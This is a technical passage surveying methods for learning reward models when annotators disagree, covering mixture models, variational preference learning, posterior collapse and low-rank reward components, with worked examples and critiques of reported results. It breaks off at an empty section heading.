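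Suppose the only unknown is how much more reward the top shelf gives than the bottom one. Ruth's value is 3 and Omar's is −3. Together they have cast 100 votes for each shelf. If the prior has a variance of 1, the posterior peaks at 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so both true values are more than 20 standard deviations from the peak. A particle filter with a million particles would put nearly all of them close to 0 and represent the posterior accurately, but the posterior describes someone who does not care which shelf the banana goes on.

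To represent both people, the likelihood has to include two rewards:

P(a over b) = α / (1 + exp(r_1(b) − r_1(a))) + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(r_2(b) − r_2(a)))

where α is the first group's share of the answers. The logarithm of this sum can bend upwards in places, so the posterior can have several peaks, and a particle filter becomes a reasonable way to explore them. As before, though, anonymous votes on a single pair cannot tell two opposed groups from one indifferent person.

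The proof no longer holds for neural networks. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* that the preference loss is convex (bowl-shaped) when training adjusts only the linear weights on top of frozen features, but not when it also adjusts the features. A neural network's posterior can therefore have many peaks even with a Bradley-Terry likelihood. Some are duplicates, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the reward unchanged. Others correspond to different reward functions that fit a small dataset about equally well.

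Each of these peaks is still a single reward function that has to account for everybody's answers, not a group of people. A peak close to Ruth's reward might appear if she answers first, but it would disappear after many answers from Omar. After ten typical votes from each, the 20 votes are about 27 million times more probable under indifference than under Ruth's reward. If the network is flexible enough, more data will favour functions that reproduce the pooled shares, even if their weights are very different.

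### Choosing questions for a crowd

A model with only one reward can also choose the wrong questions. Uncertainty about the next answer has three parts when the answer comes from a randomly chosen member of a crowd:

H(y) = I(y; θ) + I(y; z | θ) + H(y | z, θ)

Here y is the answer, θ describes the population (each group's reward and its share of people), and z is the person who answers. H is entropy, and I is the information one quantity gives about another. The first term is the uncertainty from what the designers do not yet know about the population, the second is from not knowing which person will answer, and the third is from that person's noise. Each of the three pairs in the table has a predicted split of 50/50, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit.

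| Situation | Unknown population | Unknown person | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the same option 95% of the time, but the designers don't know which | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Half the people choose a 95% of the time and half choose b 95% of the time, and the designers know this | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Everyone is indifferent, and the designers know this | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A model with one reward function has no term for the person, so it can only represent a known split between groups as missing knowledge or noise. At first, networks sampled from PreferenceEKF's belief may disagree about a contested pair, which makes it look like the pair in the first row. The program then asks about it, as if the answers would reveal a preference that everyone shares. As contradictory answers arrive, the belief narrows around 50%, the expected information gain falls towards zero, and the program treats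 the pair like the one in the last row. It has used some of its 60 questions to reach a false conclusion. Choosing questions at random would not favour contested pairs in this way, which could explain why active learning lost its advantage. The crowd test did not measure whether this happened.

Two other common selection rules could waste even more questions, because both can keep choosing the same contested pair. One picks the pair whose predicted answer has the highest entropy, and a contested pair stays at the maximum of 1 bit however many people have answered. The other picks the pair on which the sampled networks most often predict different winners. If the belief is centred on a reward gap of zero, about half the networks will predict each winner, even when all the predicted probabilities are close to 50%.

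*Active Reward Modeling* recommends balancing exploration of varied responses with comparisons between pairs that have moderate reward differences. With a crowd, the fitted difference may not describe anyone's preferences. Ruth and Omar each have a gap of 3 between the shelves, but in opposite directions, so their pooled gap is 0. A rule that selects pairs with moderate gaps would therefore skip the question that best separates them.

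The value of that question depends on what the designers want to learn. If they already know that half the population is like Ruth and half is like Omar, they learn nothing new from another anonymous vote. But if the system records who answered, a new user's vote provides 0.71 bits of information about which group that user belongs to. Active learning has worked in models that allow for several rewards, where a question can be useful because people disagree about it.

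## Fitting a separate reward for each group

To represent both Ruth and Omar, a reward model needs two reward functions and a way of deciding which answers belong to each. A mixture model provides both by assuming that the crowd consists of a few groups, each with its own reward. Designers know neither who belongs to which group nor what the rewards are, so they start with a guess. They then alternate between fitting each group's reward in the ordinary way, given the current memberships, and updating the memberships, given the current rewards.

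### Assigning people and refitting rewards

The procedure, which statisticians call expectation-maximisation, runs as follows.

1. Choose the number of groups.
2. Give each group a starting reward function.
3. Assign each annotator to a group according to how well each reward predicts their answers.
4. Refit each group's reward to its members' answers.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the assignments settle.

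Suppose there are two groups. The current guess gives the detailed, medium and concise answers rewards of 1, 0 and −1 in the first group, and −1, 0 and 1 in the second. An annotator called Ines has compared all three pairs of answers.

| Ines's choice | Probability in the first group | Probability in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed over concise | 88% | 12% |
| Medium over concise | 73% | 27% |
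| Medium over detailed | 27% | 73% |
| All three (product) | 17.3% | 2.3% |

If the first group currently has 60% of the people and the second has 40%, the probability that Ines belongs to the first is

0.6 × 0.173 / (0.6 × 0.173 + 0.4 × 0.023) = 0.92

A "soft" assignment gives Ines's answers a weight of 0.92 in refitting the first reward and 0.08 in refitting the second. A "hard" assignment puts all three of her answers in the first group. Either way, her vote for medium over detailed narrows the gap between those two in the first group's reward, and the next round starts from the new rewards.

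Three answers may not be enough to identify a person's group. Suppose there are two equally large groups whose fitted rewards are already correct, and on every question the two options differ in reward by 1, in opposite directions for the two groups. Assigning people to groups from three answers each would still misplace 18% of them. With 15 answers each, that would fall to about 3%.

The same procedure can assign each label, rather than each annotator, to a group. This needs no annotator IDs but leaves much less evidence for each assignment. Assigning annotators, however, assumes that they never change groups, which is wrong for a timid driver who drives aggressively when in a hurry.

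### Learning two rewards from rankings

Myers and colleagues treat each ranking separately and do not tell the algorithm who gave it. If group m supplies a share α_m of the rankings, a ranking of K behaviours has probability

P(ranking) = Σ_m α_m × P_m(1st choice) × P_m(2nd choice) × … × P_m(last choice)

where each P_m is the Plackett-Luce probability of picking that behaviour from those still unranked, using group m's reward. The reward is a weighted sum of measured features. For a simulated lunar lander there are eight, including the final distance from the landing pad, and for the robot with the banana there are 13.

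The researchers use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm to estimate a posterior over all the weights and shares together, rather than alternating between assigning and refitting. The algorithm proposes random steps through the possible settings and is more likely to accept a step if the new setting makes the observed rankings more probable. The researchers run 100 walks of 200 steps each and keep the last setting from each walk.

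The program then searches for the set of behaviours whose ranking should reveal the most about the weights and shares. Every sampled setting already contains two rewards, so the program does not treat a known disagreement between groups as uncertainty.

To compare fitting one reward with fitting two, the researchers simulated 100 pairs of people with random weights, who answered 15 randomly chosen questions. Each question asked for a ranking of six behaviours, which is enough in principle to identify two groups. The two-reward model's error fell with more answers. The one-reward model's median error stayed roughly constant, and its mean error rose because of a few pairs of people who wanted very different things.

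The one-reward model could not have done well on this measure. The error is the sum of the squared distances from the learned weights to both people's true weights, and no single set of weights can bring that sum below half the squared distance between the two people's weights. A simulation with five true groups was a fairer test because it scored predictions of new rankings. A one-reward model again did significantly worse than models with several rewards.

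Two user studies tested the choice of questions. In the lander study, 24 people ranked recorded flights. Before each ranking, they saw an on-screen instruction either to land softly, with probability 60%, or to stay in the air as long as possible. The two modes therefore came from the instructions, and the same person could give rankings of both kinds. In the banana study, 26 people worked in 13 pairs and followed their own preferences. For each question, one randomly chosen member of the pair answered.

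Each person or pair answered 15 active questions, 15 random ones and 10 more for testing. In the lander study, 9 or 10 active questions worked as well as 15 random ones, a reduction of about 35%. In the banana study, the reduction was about 10%.

Those savings come from comparing two ways of questioning people, both using the two-reward model. The researchers also compared that model with a one-reward baseline on the human data. For the lander, the average log-likelihood of a test ranking was −5.91 with two rewards and −8.23 with one. Guessing at random among the 720 possible rankings would score −6.58. For the banana, the scores were −4.70 with two rewards and −5.21 with one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

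The baseline added up the features of each top-ranked behaviour and ignored the rest of the ranking, so a properly fitted single reward might have done better. The strongest evidence that two rewards work better than one therefore comes from cases where the researchers supplied the two modes themselves.

### Sorting simulated and real annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues use hard assignment, which places each annotator in exactly one group. Their algorithm uses each group's reward model to compute the Bradley-Terry probability of every choice an annotator made, then multiplies these probabilities. It assigns the annotator to the group with the highest product and retrains each group's reward model on its members' choices. The designers choose the number of groups and supply a pretrained reward model for each.

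The algorithm was tested on 60 annotators simulated by GPT-4, split evenly between two groups. After four rounds, it had assigned every annotator to the correct group. It did similarly well on two other pairs of groups.

The groups were easy to separate because the two in each pair had nearly opposite instructions. In the first pair, one group wanted answers for a schoolchild and the other wanted answers for a PhD student. The second pair wanted brief and very informative answers, respectively, and the third wanted friendly and unfriendly ones. It also helped that members of each group shared the same preferences, the groups were the same size, and the algorithm was set in advance to find two groups.

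Results with real annotators have been much less clear. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used comparisons of Reddit post summaries, each labeled with a worker ID. They learned a short vector for each of 21 workers, used the vectors to split the workers into two groups, and trained a reward model for each group. The two models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on everybody.

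All three models do barely better than chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the workers form groups. The similarities between workers are also weak evidence. The highest similarity that Shashidhar and colleagues list for vectors of eight numbers is 0.80, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Among 21 random vectors of that length, about one pair would be that similar.

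*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* tests a case between these two, with 30 scripted users who weigh criteria such as stability and energy efficiency differently. Each user marks 50 clips as good or bad. The method, PREC, first trains a network on unlabeled robot movements, then alternates between assigning users to groups and refitting a small reward model for each group on top of that network.

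The researchers used the silhouette score to measure how compact the groups were in terms of the users' true weights. With two groups, PREC scored 0.64, compared with 0.38 for fitting a separate reward to each user before clustering the results. With five groups, the scores were 0.54 and 0.12. Fifty labels are too few to fit a reliable reward for each person, whereas PREC pools the labels of similar users while it is still identifying which users are similar. The method has not yet been tested on real people.

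### Experts that see the clip but not the annotator

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, take a different approach to conflicting labels, a "mixture of experts". Their reward model reads a clip of a robot's states and actions, and four experts, each a separate part of the network, score it. A router, another small network, reads a summary of the clip and gives each expert a weight g, with the four weights adding up to 1. The clip's reward is the weighted average:

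R(clip) = g_1(clip) × R_1(clip) + … + g_4(clip) × R_4(clip)

During training, a label mostly changes the experts that have high weights for the two clips it compares. A penalty keeps each expert's average weight near one quarter. Without it, the router relied on a single expert within 1,000 rounds of training.

For the running and maze tasks, the researchers used the Uni-RLHF crowd labels, which Zhou and Biyik also used. For five robot-arm tasks, they used labels from 10 annotators. They trained policies on the learned rewards and compared the results. The first two rows of the table use a scale where an expert scores 100, and the third gives the success rate.

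| Tasks | Scores each moment separately | Reads the whole clip, one expert | Reads the whole clip, four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 60.7 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Mazes | 25.6 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm | 62.7% | 73.4% | 74.6% |

Most of the improvement came from processing whole clips instead of scoring each moment separately. The four experts added about seven points on running tasks and little on the robot arm. PreferenceEKF scores each moment separately, so these results support the suspicion that its trouble with crowd labels came partly from limits on what its reward model could represent.

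PrefMoE's experts cannot correspond to groups of people because the router never receives the annotator's identity. R therefore gives each clip the same reward no matter who is judging. PrefMoE is a single reward function with several internal parts, so it would still pool Ruth's and Omar's votes.

The experts could correspond to kinds of situation. Yuan, Wang and colleagues suggest that in one Hopper task, one expert specialises in a stable gait and another in forward progress, but they report no test of this. They also attribute the results on individual tasks to how much annotators disagreed, without measuring disagreement. One of these explanations is for why a single expert won in the medium maze, but in their own results four experts scored higher there, 65.1 to 60.4.

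Part of the gain probably comes from handling noisy labels better. When the researchers reversed an extra 30% of the labels at random, the advantage of four experts over one on running tasks grew from 7 points to about 17. Random reversals don't reflect group preferences, so the experts must also help the model resist errors.

Another experiment varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100. Using one expert worked about as well as using four with 10 annotators but much worse with 100, which would fit the idea that the experts capture differences between people. However, the researchers do not explain how they selected Uni-RLHF's labels by annotator without annotator IDs.

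*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also assigns labels by situation, here the prompt to a language model. It takes a weighted average of the groups' choice probabilities, not their rewards, so it can represent a crowd in which 60% always choose one answer and 40% always choose the other. The weights depend on the prompt, and a second training stage adjusts them using context such as a user's instructions.

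Much of the training data consists of ratings on several criteria, which Shen and colleagues split into separate comparisons and mixed together. The groups the model finds may therefore represent criteria, such as helpfulness or brevity, rather than kinds of people.

### Varying the strength of preference

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, keep one reward function but let people differ in how strongly they follow it. Their method modifies direct preference optimisation, where a number β multiplies every reward gap. Standard training fixes β. MixDPO learns a distribution of β and averages over it:

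P(a over b) = average over β of 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(a) − r(b))))

If the gap is 2 and β is 1 for every answer, the model predicts that 88% will choose a. If β is 0.2 for half the answers and 1.8 for the other half, the average β is still 1, but the prediction falls to 79%.

The distribution allows only positive values of β, so everyone in the model favours the same option. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in the strength of preferences but not in their direction. In the 60/40 population, a distribution of strengths could match the votes almost perfectly by treating 80% of them as coin tosses and the other 20% as firm votes for the longer answer. The model would then include nobody who prefers the shorter answer, although 40% of the real annotators do.

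The researchers trained language models on three datasets and had GPT-4 Turbo compare their answers with those of the same models before preference training. On PRISM, the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model rose from 51.1% with standard training to 62.3% with MixDPO using a gamma distribution. The paper's appendix gives 58.7% and 64.0% for the same settings, so the improvement may be closer to five points than eleven. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the gamma version lowered the win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%, while a lognormal version raised it to 71.7%.

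The researchers propose the learned spread of β as a measure of how much preferences vary in a dataset. It was generally lower on Anthropic's data than on PRISM or Community Alignment. The 60/40 example is a reason for caution, because a wide spread may mean that some people care more than others, or it may be the only way the model can represent people who want opposite things.

### How mixture fits fail

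A mixture can fit the data well on average and still describe the people badly, and one reason is that it has the wrong number of groups. With too few, people who consistently give opposite answers to the same questions are put in the same group. With too many, two groups may have nearly identical rewards, or the groups may change when the designers refit the model to half the people.

Training loss is no help in choosing the number of groups, because an extra group never makes the best possible fit worse. How well a model predicts held-out answers is a better guide, but an imprecise one. In the simulation with five true groups, Myers and colleagues found that models with five and seven groups predicted best, but a model with three was not significantly worse. If preferences form a continuum, no number of groups is correct. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* leaves the choice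 to the company, which has to test and validate a separate policy for each group.

A small group can also be merged into a larger one even when the fitting works perfectly. Suppose a crowd contains three types of people, and each person has given enough answers to make their type clear.

| Type | Share of people | How often they choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 50% | 95% |
| Mild | 45% | 60% |
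| Opposed | 5% | 5% |

With two groups, the fit puts the opposed people in with the mild ones, because this gives a loss of 0.44 per answer, compared with 0.51 when the opposed people have their own group. The combined group's reward slightly favours longer answers. The average score is good, but the opposed people's own answers score −0.78, worse than the −0.693 for guessing. Checking held-out scores person by person would reveal this. A third group would separate the opposed people from the mild ones and reduce the loss to 0.41.

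Some safeguards against unstable groups work against minorities. PrefMoE penalises unequal use of its experts, and MiCRo has a similar penalty, but real groups may differ in size. PREC instead uses a "leak", which gives every user a small weight in the groups they do not belong to. This keeps a small group from overfitting its members' labels and then attracting the wrong users in the next round. On the simulated Walker, the leak raised the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of users from 0.36 to 0.48, though on another robot it made almost no difference.

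But if a group has three members in a crowd of 100, and 5% of each outsider's weight leaks into the group, the 97 outsiders have a combined weight of 4.85 there, compared with 3 for the members. The group's reward could then follow the outsiders' preferences.

Poor starting points cause a different failure. If both groups start with the same reward, every annotator fits both equally well, both refits use the same weighted answers, and the two rewards remain identical. Even rewards that start out different can reach a fit that no small change improves, although a better one exists. PREC's convergence theorem guarantees that its objective never gets worse from one round to the next, but not that it reaches the best value.

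Sampling methods have a similar problem. Myers and colleagues show that one long random walk can spend too much time around some peaks of the posterior and neglect others, while many short walks from different starting points cover them more evenly. With either approach, designers should repeat the fit from several starts. If the runs produce different groups, the one with the best score is the natural choice, but small differences in score mean that the data do not settle who belongs together. (The numbering of the groups is arbitrary, so they have to match the groups up before comparing runs.)

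Finally, some people fit no group, and the assignment step can't identify them because it only compares how well the groups fit. Ines likes the medium answer best, which neither group does, yet the calculation gave a 92% probability that she belongs with the people who like detail. If she answered the same three questions ten times in the same way, that probability would be very close to 100%, but the group's reward would still rank the detailed answer above the medium one she prefers.

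Repeated errors on the same kind of question are the clearest sign of such a person. Ines alone could be an exception, but many people like her would justify a third group. If people fall between the groups in many different ways, a continuous description of each person would work better than any number of groups.

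## Inferring each person's reward from a few answers

A model that describes each person by a few numbers can represent Ines, who likes the medium-length answer best. Suppose each person has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the detailed answer gets a reward of z₁, the medium answer z₂ and the concise answer −z₁.

| Person | z₁ | z₂ | Detailed | Medium | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes detail | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
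| Likes brevity | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ines | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

The designers don't have to decide what the numbers mean, because training on many people's answers can find numbers that predict well. It is harder to estimate a new person's numbers, because people won't compare thousands of pairs before using a chatbot, so the estimate has to come from a handful of answers.

### Variational preference learning

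Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, trains two networks together. An encoder takes some of one person's answers and estimates that person's latent vector z, a list of numbers like the two above. A reward model then takes an option and z and returns r(option, z). Each training step runs as follows.

1. The program picks an annotator and a batch of comparisons that the annotator has answered.
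2. The encoder summarises each comparison, combines the summaries, and outputs a bell curve (a mean and a standard deviation) for each number in z.
3. The program draws a vector z from those curves.
4. The reward model uses z to predict the annotator's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula.
5. Both networks change slightly to raise the objective.

The objective is

average log P(answer given the options and z) − β × KL(the person's curves, standard normal curves)

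The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, with weight β, that pulls the encoder's output towards curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the starting assumption about a person who has answered nothing. For a single number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)/2. If the encoder gives Ines's z₂ a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is 2.3. If it outputs the starting curve, the divergence is zero. The penalty keeps the encoder from drawing extreme conclusions from thin evidence. (With β at 1, the objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the answers averaged over all possible vectors, which would be too slow to compute exactly.)

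For language models, a pretrained model first turns every prompt and response into a list of numbers, so the encoder does not have to read long texts. With larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues also had to show each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different batch of the same person's answers.

The data must link answers from the same person, but an ID that lasts for one batch is enough. The method needs no names or demographic details.

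A new person answers a few questions, and the encoder estimates their z from the answers. A single policy, trained with z as an extra input, then adapts to that person. The system can choose the questions whose answers should reveal the most about z. In simulated control tasks, this matched the performance of random questions while asking half as many.

### Putting everyone's rewards on one scale

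Comparisons show how large a person's rewards are only if the person sometimes answers inconsistently. If someone is always consistent, multiplying all their rewards by ten makes their recorded answers more probable, so the data set no upper limit on the rewards. Poddar and colleagues found that different vectors produced rewards of vastly different sizes, which makes it hard to train one policy for everybody.

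They replace each reward with the average probability that the person prefers that option to the others in the data:

scaled reward(a, z) = average of P(a over b, given z) across options b

The table applies this to three people who all like detail.

| Original rewards (detailed, medium, concise) | Scaled rewards |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0, −0.3 | 0.61, 0.50, 0.39 |
| 3, 0, −3 | 0.98, 0.50, 0.02 |
| 30, 0, −30 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.00 |

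A tenfold difference between the last two people almost disappears, but the nearly indifferent person still has smaller gaps. The scaled reward is one person's Borda count. If that person follows the Bradley-Terry formula, it always keeps the original order, and only the spacing depends on which other options are in the data.

### Accuracy on simulated users

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that GPT-4 had scored for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each simulated user cared about one of these scores and always chose the response that scored higher on it. The encoder estimated z from two to eight answers to questions drawn from a fixed survey.

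With two types of user, one favoring helpfulness and the other honesty, variational preference learning predicted 75% of choices, compared with 50% for a single reward. With all four types, it predicted 61%, compared with 53% for the single reward. Distributional preference learning, which has no variable representing the person, did no better than the single reward.

The single reward scored 50% because the researchers had removed every pair on which all the users agreed or were indifferent, so the score doesn't measure how well the reward was trained. With two types of user, the types disagreed on every remaining pair, so a single reward that was right about one type had to be wrong about the other. With four types, a majority still agreed on some pairs, so the single reward could score slightly above chance by following the majority.

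Another of their datasets shows the effect of this filter. Two simulated users agreed on the best and worst of four pets but disagreed about cats and dogs. Using z raised accuracy from 63% to 100% on the disputed pairs alone, but only from 95% to 100% on all pairs. Removing the agreed pairs is a sensible way to test whether a model can represent disagreement, but it exaggerates the improvement users would notice.

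The method was fairly robust to careless answers. It still beat the single reward when the researchers reversed a quarter of the survey answers at test time, and it matched the single reward when they reversed half, which makes the answers uninformative.

### Posterior collapse

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) tried variational preference learning on UltraFeedback with newer language models and found that it no longer outperformed a single reward. The table gives the accuracies for the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters, and includes the researchers' own method.

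| | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Variational preference learning | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 63.7% | 62.2% |

These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because the test sets must differ. A single reward could not reach 62.6% if two equally common types always gave opposite answers to the same pairs. On this test, variational preference learning gained no advantage from using people's answers.

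Kim and Kim attribute the failure to posterior collapse, a known problem with this kind of encoder in which the encoder outputs the same curves for everyone and the reward model stops using z. They suggest two reasons. Early in training, z is a poor summary of noisy choices between long texts, so the reward model learns to ignore it. The reward model can also predict many choices from the prompt and response alone. Once the reward model ignores z, the encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by outputting the starting curves for everyone.

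To detect collapse, they reverse all of a person's answers and give them to the encoder again. In the Bradley-Terry formula, reversing every answer has the same effect as changing the sign of every reward, so the reversed answers describe someone with exactly opposite tastes. In a successful run on the pets data, the means in z changed sign and the standard deviations stayed the same, while in a collapsed run the means stayed the same too.

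They also count how many of the 1,024 numbers in z vary from person to person. With four types of user, none of them varied in either language model at any of three values of β spanning a hundredfold range, so lowering the penalty did not solve the problem. With two types, about 90% of the numbers varied at the middle value of β and none at the lowest, yet accuracy was almost identical, at 62.7% and 62.5%. A vector can evidently vary between people without helping to predict their choices. It might, for example, reflect which survey questions a person received. A more direct check, which Kim and Kim also use, is whether the estimated vector predicts a person's choices better than a random vector does.

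Their remedy has three parts.

- An extra term in the loss pushes the encoder to give mirrored means, and equal standard deviations, for a person and that person's imaginary opposite.
- A series of reversible transformations, called a normalising flow, bends the bell curves into more complicated shapes. It handles the information that reverses with the answers separately from the information that does not.
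- The vector z rescales and shifts the representation of each response, so the model can rely on z more when it is informative.

On the four-type data, the first part alone left accuracy at 57.2%, the flow alone raised it to 59.1%, and the two together raised it to 62.1%. The third part added almost nothing there, but when the researchers made the labels noisy by reversing a quarter of them, it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 58.1% to 61.4%.

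The gain over a single reward was about five points with four types and one point with two. With four types, the smaller model's gain fell from 4.5 points to 1.2 when it had only two to four comparisons from each person.

The mirror is an idealisation. Most people prefer correct answers to wrong ones, so a real annotator's exact opposite would rarely exist. The extra term still trains the encoder to describe such people.

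### Rewards built from shared components

A simpler family of methods does without the encoder. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of components that everyone shares:

r_i(a) = w_i1 × φ_1(a) + w_i2 × φ_2(a) + … + w_iJ × φ_J(a)

Here φ_1(a) to φ_J(a) are learned features of option a, and w_i1 to w_iJ are person i's weights on those features. One feature might measure length and another warmth. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) uses this form to study recent methods, including Bose and colleagues' low-rank reward models and Shenfeld and colleagues' reward factorisation.

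Both names come from matrix algebra. The rewards form a table with a row for each person and a column for each option. If there are J components, the table has rank at most J and is the product of a table of people's weights and a table of the options' features. The features can then be learned from thousands of people's answers, although no one person has answered enough questions to learn them from that person alone.

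For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the J weights need fitting, which is an ordinary logistic regression. For a given number of answers, predictions become less accurate as the number of components grows. Suppose two options typically differ by 1 on each component and the questions are close calls. After 16 answers, each weight is uncertain by about 0.5, so the error in a predicted reward gap is about 0.7 with two components and 1.6 with ten, which would be enough to reverse many predictions. But with too few components, the model cannot describe everyone.

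If length were the only component, for example, the model could not describe Ines. Whatever her weight, the medium answer's reward would lie between the other two. An ideal-point model can handle her with the same feature. It gives each person a favourite position u_i and lowers an option's reward with its distance from that position:

r_i(a) = −|φ(a) − u_i|²

Suppose the detailed, medium and concise answers have lengths of 1, 0 and −1, and each answer's reward is the negative of the squared distance between its length and a person's ideal. If Ines's ideal is 0, the rewards are −1, 0 and −1, so she prefers the medium answer. For someone whose ideal is 1, the rewards are 0, −1 and −4. Chen and colleagues introduced PAL, a method of this kind for language models, in 2024.

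Ideal-point models are closely related to weighted sums. Multiplying out the square gives

r_i(a) = 2u_i·φ(a) − |φ(a)|² − |u_i|²

The last term is the same for every option, so it cancels in any comparison. The rest is a weighted sum with one additional component, −|φ(a)|², to which everyone gives the same weight.

### How diverse the users must be

The shared components can be learned only if people weigh them differently. Suppose the true components are length and warmth, and every training annotator gives them equal weight. Their answers then depend only on the sum of the two, so the model could not separate length from warmth however many of these answers it saw, and it would fail a new user who likes long, cold answers.

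Kang turns this into a condition on the weights. Write each person's weights as a vector w_i and average the matrices w_i w_iᵀ over the users. If the result has full rank, every direction in the space of components matters to somebody. That takes at least as many users as components. (Even then, the data determine the components only up to a change of coordinates. A model might learn "length plus warmth" and "length minus warmth" instead, with identical predictions.)

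Full rank is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Kang's exact condition concerns only the directions that could change which response is best for some user. When it holds, the total reward users lose to wrong recommendations eventually stops growing (bounded regret) under a simple system that keeps refitting its model and favouring the responses it currently rates highest. Kang proves that when the condition fails, the loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions, for any method in a broad class. Both results assume that the system knows which user it is serving.

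The second result may never apply. Kang also assumes that the set of candidate models is compact and that, in every candidate, each user's best response beats the alternatives by at least a fixed margin. Diversity could fail only if some pairs of candidates had rewards that grew more and more alike while their recommendations stayed different, and the fixed margin seems to rule that out. Kang's theorem about learning from a fixed dataset does not list diversity as a condition. Diversity still affects how much data is needed, since wrong models are harder to detect when users resemble one another.

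In a simulation with 10 users and 10 components, most wrong recommendations came early in the 400,000 rounds, and the total loss soon levelled off. Kang had checked beforehand that these users were diverse enough, so the simulation does not test the case where they aren't.

### Shared components from anonymous labels

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) proposes P3L, a method for simulated robots that learns shared components without knowing who gave which label. This is surprising because anonymous comparisons reveal little about groups. The anonymous version works in four steps.

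1. A network learns to summarise each recorded behaviour as a vector φ. It sees the same recording with different parts hidden and learns to give both versions similar vectors, and to give other recordings different ones. This step uses no preference labels.
2. For each labelled pair, the program computes the difference d = φ(preferred) − φ(rejected).
3. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. The program keeps each direction and its opposite, because people may want more or less of the same thing.
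4. A new user compares some pairs. The program weights each direction by how well it predicts the user's answers, and the weighted sum of directions gives the user's reward.

The preference labels enter only at step 2, where they decide the sign of d. If an annotator had made the opposite choice, d would become −d. PCA, however, works from the covariance matrix

C = (average of d dᵀ) − m mᵀ

where m is the average of all the differences. Since (−d)(−d)ᵀ = d dᵀ, the first term is the same whatever the annotators chose. The labels can therefore affect the directions only through m. Some versions of PCA skip the subtraction of m mᵀ, and Kalra and colleagues do not specify which they use. Without the subtraction, the labels have no effect on the directions at all.

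With it, the effect is small when annotators disagree and takes an odd form when they agree. Suppose the options differ in length and warmth, each difference follows a standard normal distribution, and annotators judge by length alone.

| Annotators | Average difference in length (m) | Variance in length | Variance in warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half prefer longer, half shorter | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
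| 60% prefer longer, 40% shorter | 0.16 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| All prefer longer | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

When everyone prefers longer answers, length has the smallest variance, so a method that kept only the direction with the largest variance would keep warmth, which nobody considered.

From anonymous labels, this method can thus learn at most the crowd's average preference, which a pooled reward would also capture. It cannot learn how many groups there are or which preferences go together. The directions mainly describe how the recorded behaviours differ, which can still be useful. If the recordings show a robot arm reaching for different targets, the main differences between them are also what users are likely to disagree about. But a preference about something that hardly varies in the recordings could be lost when the program keeps only a few directions.

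The personal information comes from the new user. In the tests, each simulated user cared about one objective, such as driving fast or opening a microwave, and first answered between 15 and 250 questions. The table shows the share of the users' further choices that each method predicted correctly. The version of P3L with IDs uses the IDs to train the network in step 1.

| Task | New user's answers | Single reward | Variational preference learning | P3L with IDs | P3L, anonymous |
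|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 3 objectives | 30 | 70% | 67% | 85% | 79% |
| Reaching, 4 targets | 60 | 55% | 52% | 93% | 94% |
| Humanoid, 5 objectives | 250 | 76% | 75% | 88% | 78% |
| Kitchen, 2 tasks | 15 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Kitchen, 4 tasks | 180 | 55% | 52% | 78% | 72% |

The single reward gets no information about the new user, so these comparisons do not measure how much the crowd's labels contributed. Replacing those labels with coin flips would measure it, and by the argument above, the anonymous version should do almost as well with the coin flips. Its results with unfamiliar users also suggest this. When Kalra and colleagues left out all the labels from one type of user on the reaching task, the anonymous version still predicted 94% of that type's choices.

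More answers from a user help less than one might expect, because the weight of each direction depends on the *average* log-probability of the answers and so does not sharpen as they accumulate. If one direction predicts every answer with a reward gap of 1, it gets a weight of 0.73 and its opposite gets 0.27, whether the user has given ten answers or a thousand. The predicted winner is also the same for both numbers of answers, which may be why the method reached about 90% on the reaching task with few answers.

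Predicting choices was also much easier than producing the right behaviour. Knowing who gave each label made a large difference in the hardest test, which had four kitchen tasks. Policies succeeded 66% of the time when trained on rewards from the version with IDs, 5% with the anonymous version's rewards, and 0% with a single reward.

Kalra and colleagues report that variational preference learning collapsed on the kitchen and humanoid tasks. The encoder began to output invalid numbers, a numerical failure that differs from the collapse Kim and Kim describe. Kalra and colleagues avoided it by giving the encoder fewer answers at a time, which may have weakened the method in this comparison.

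### Results with real people

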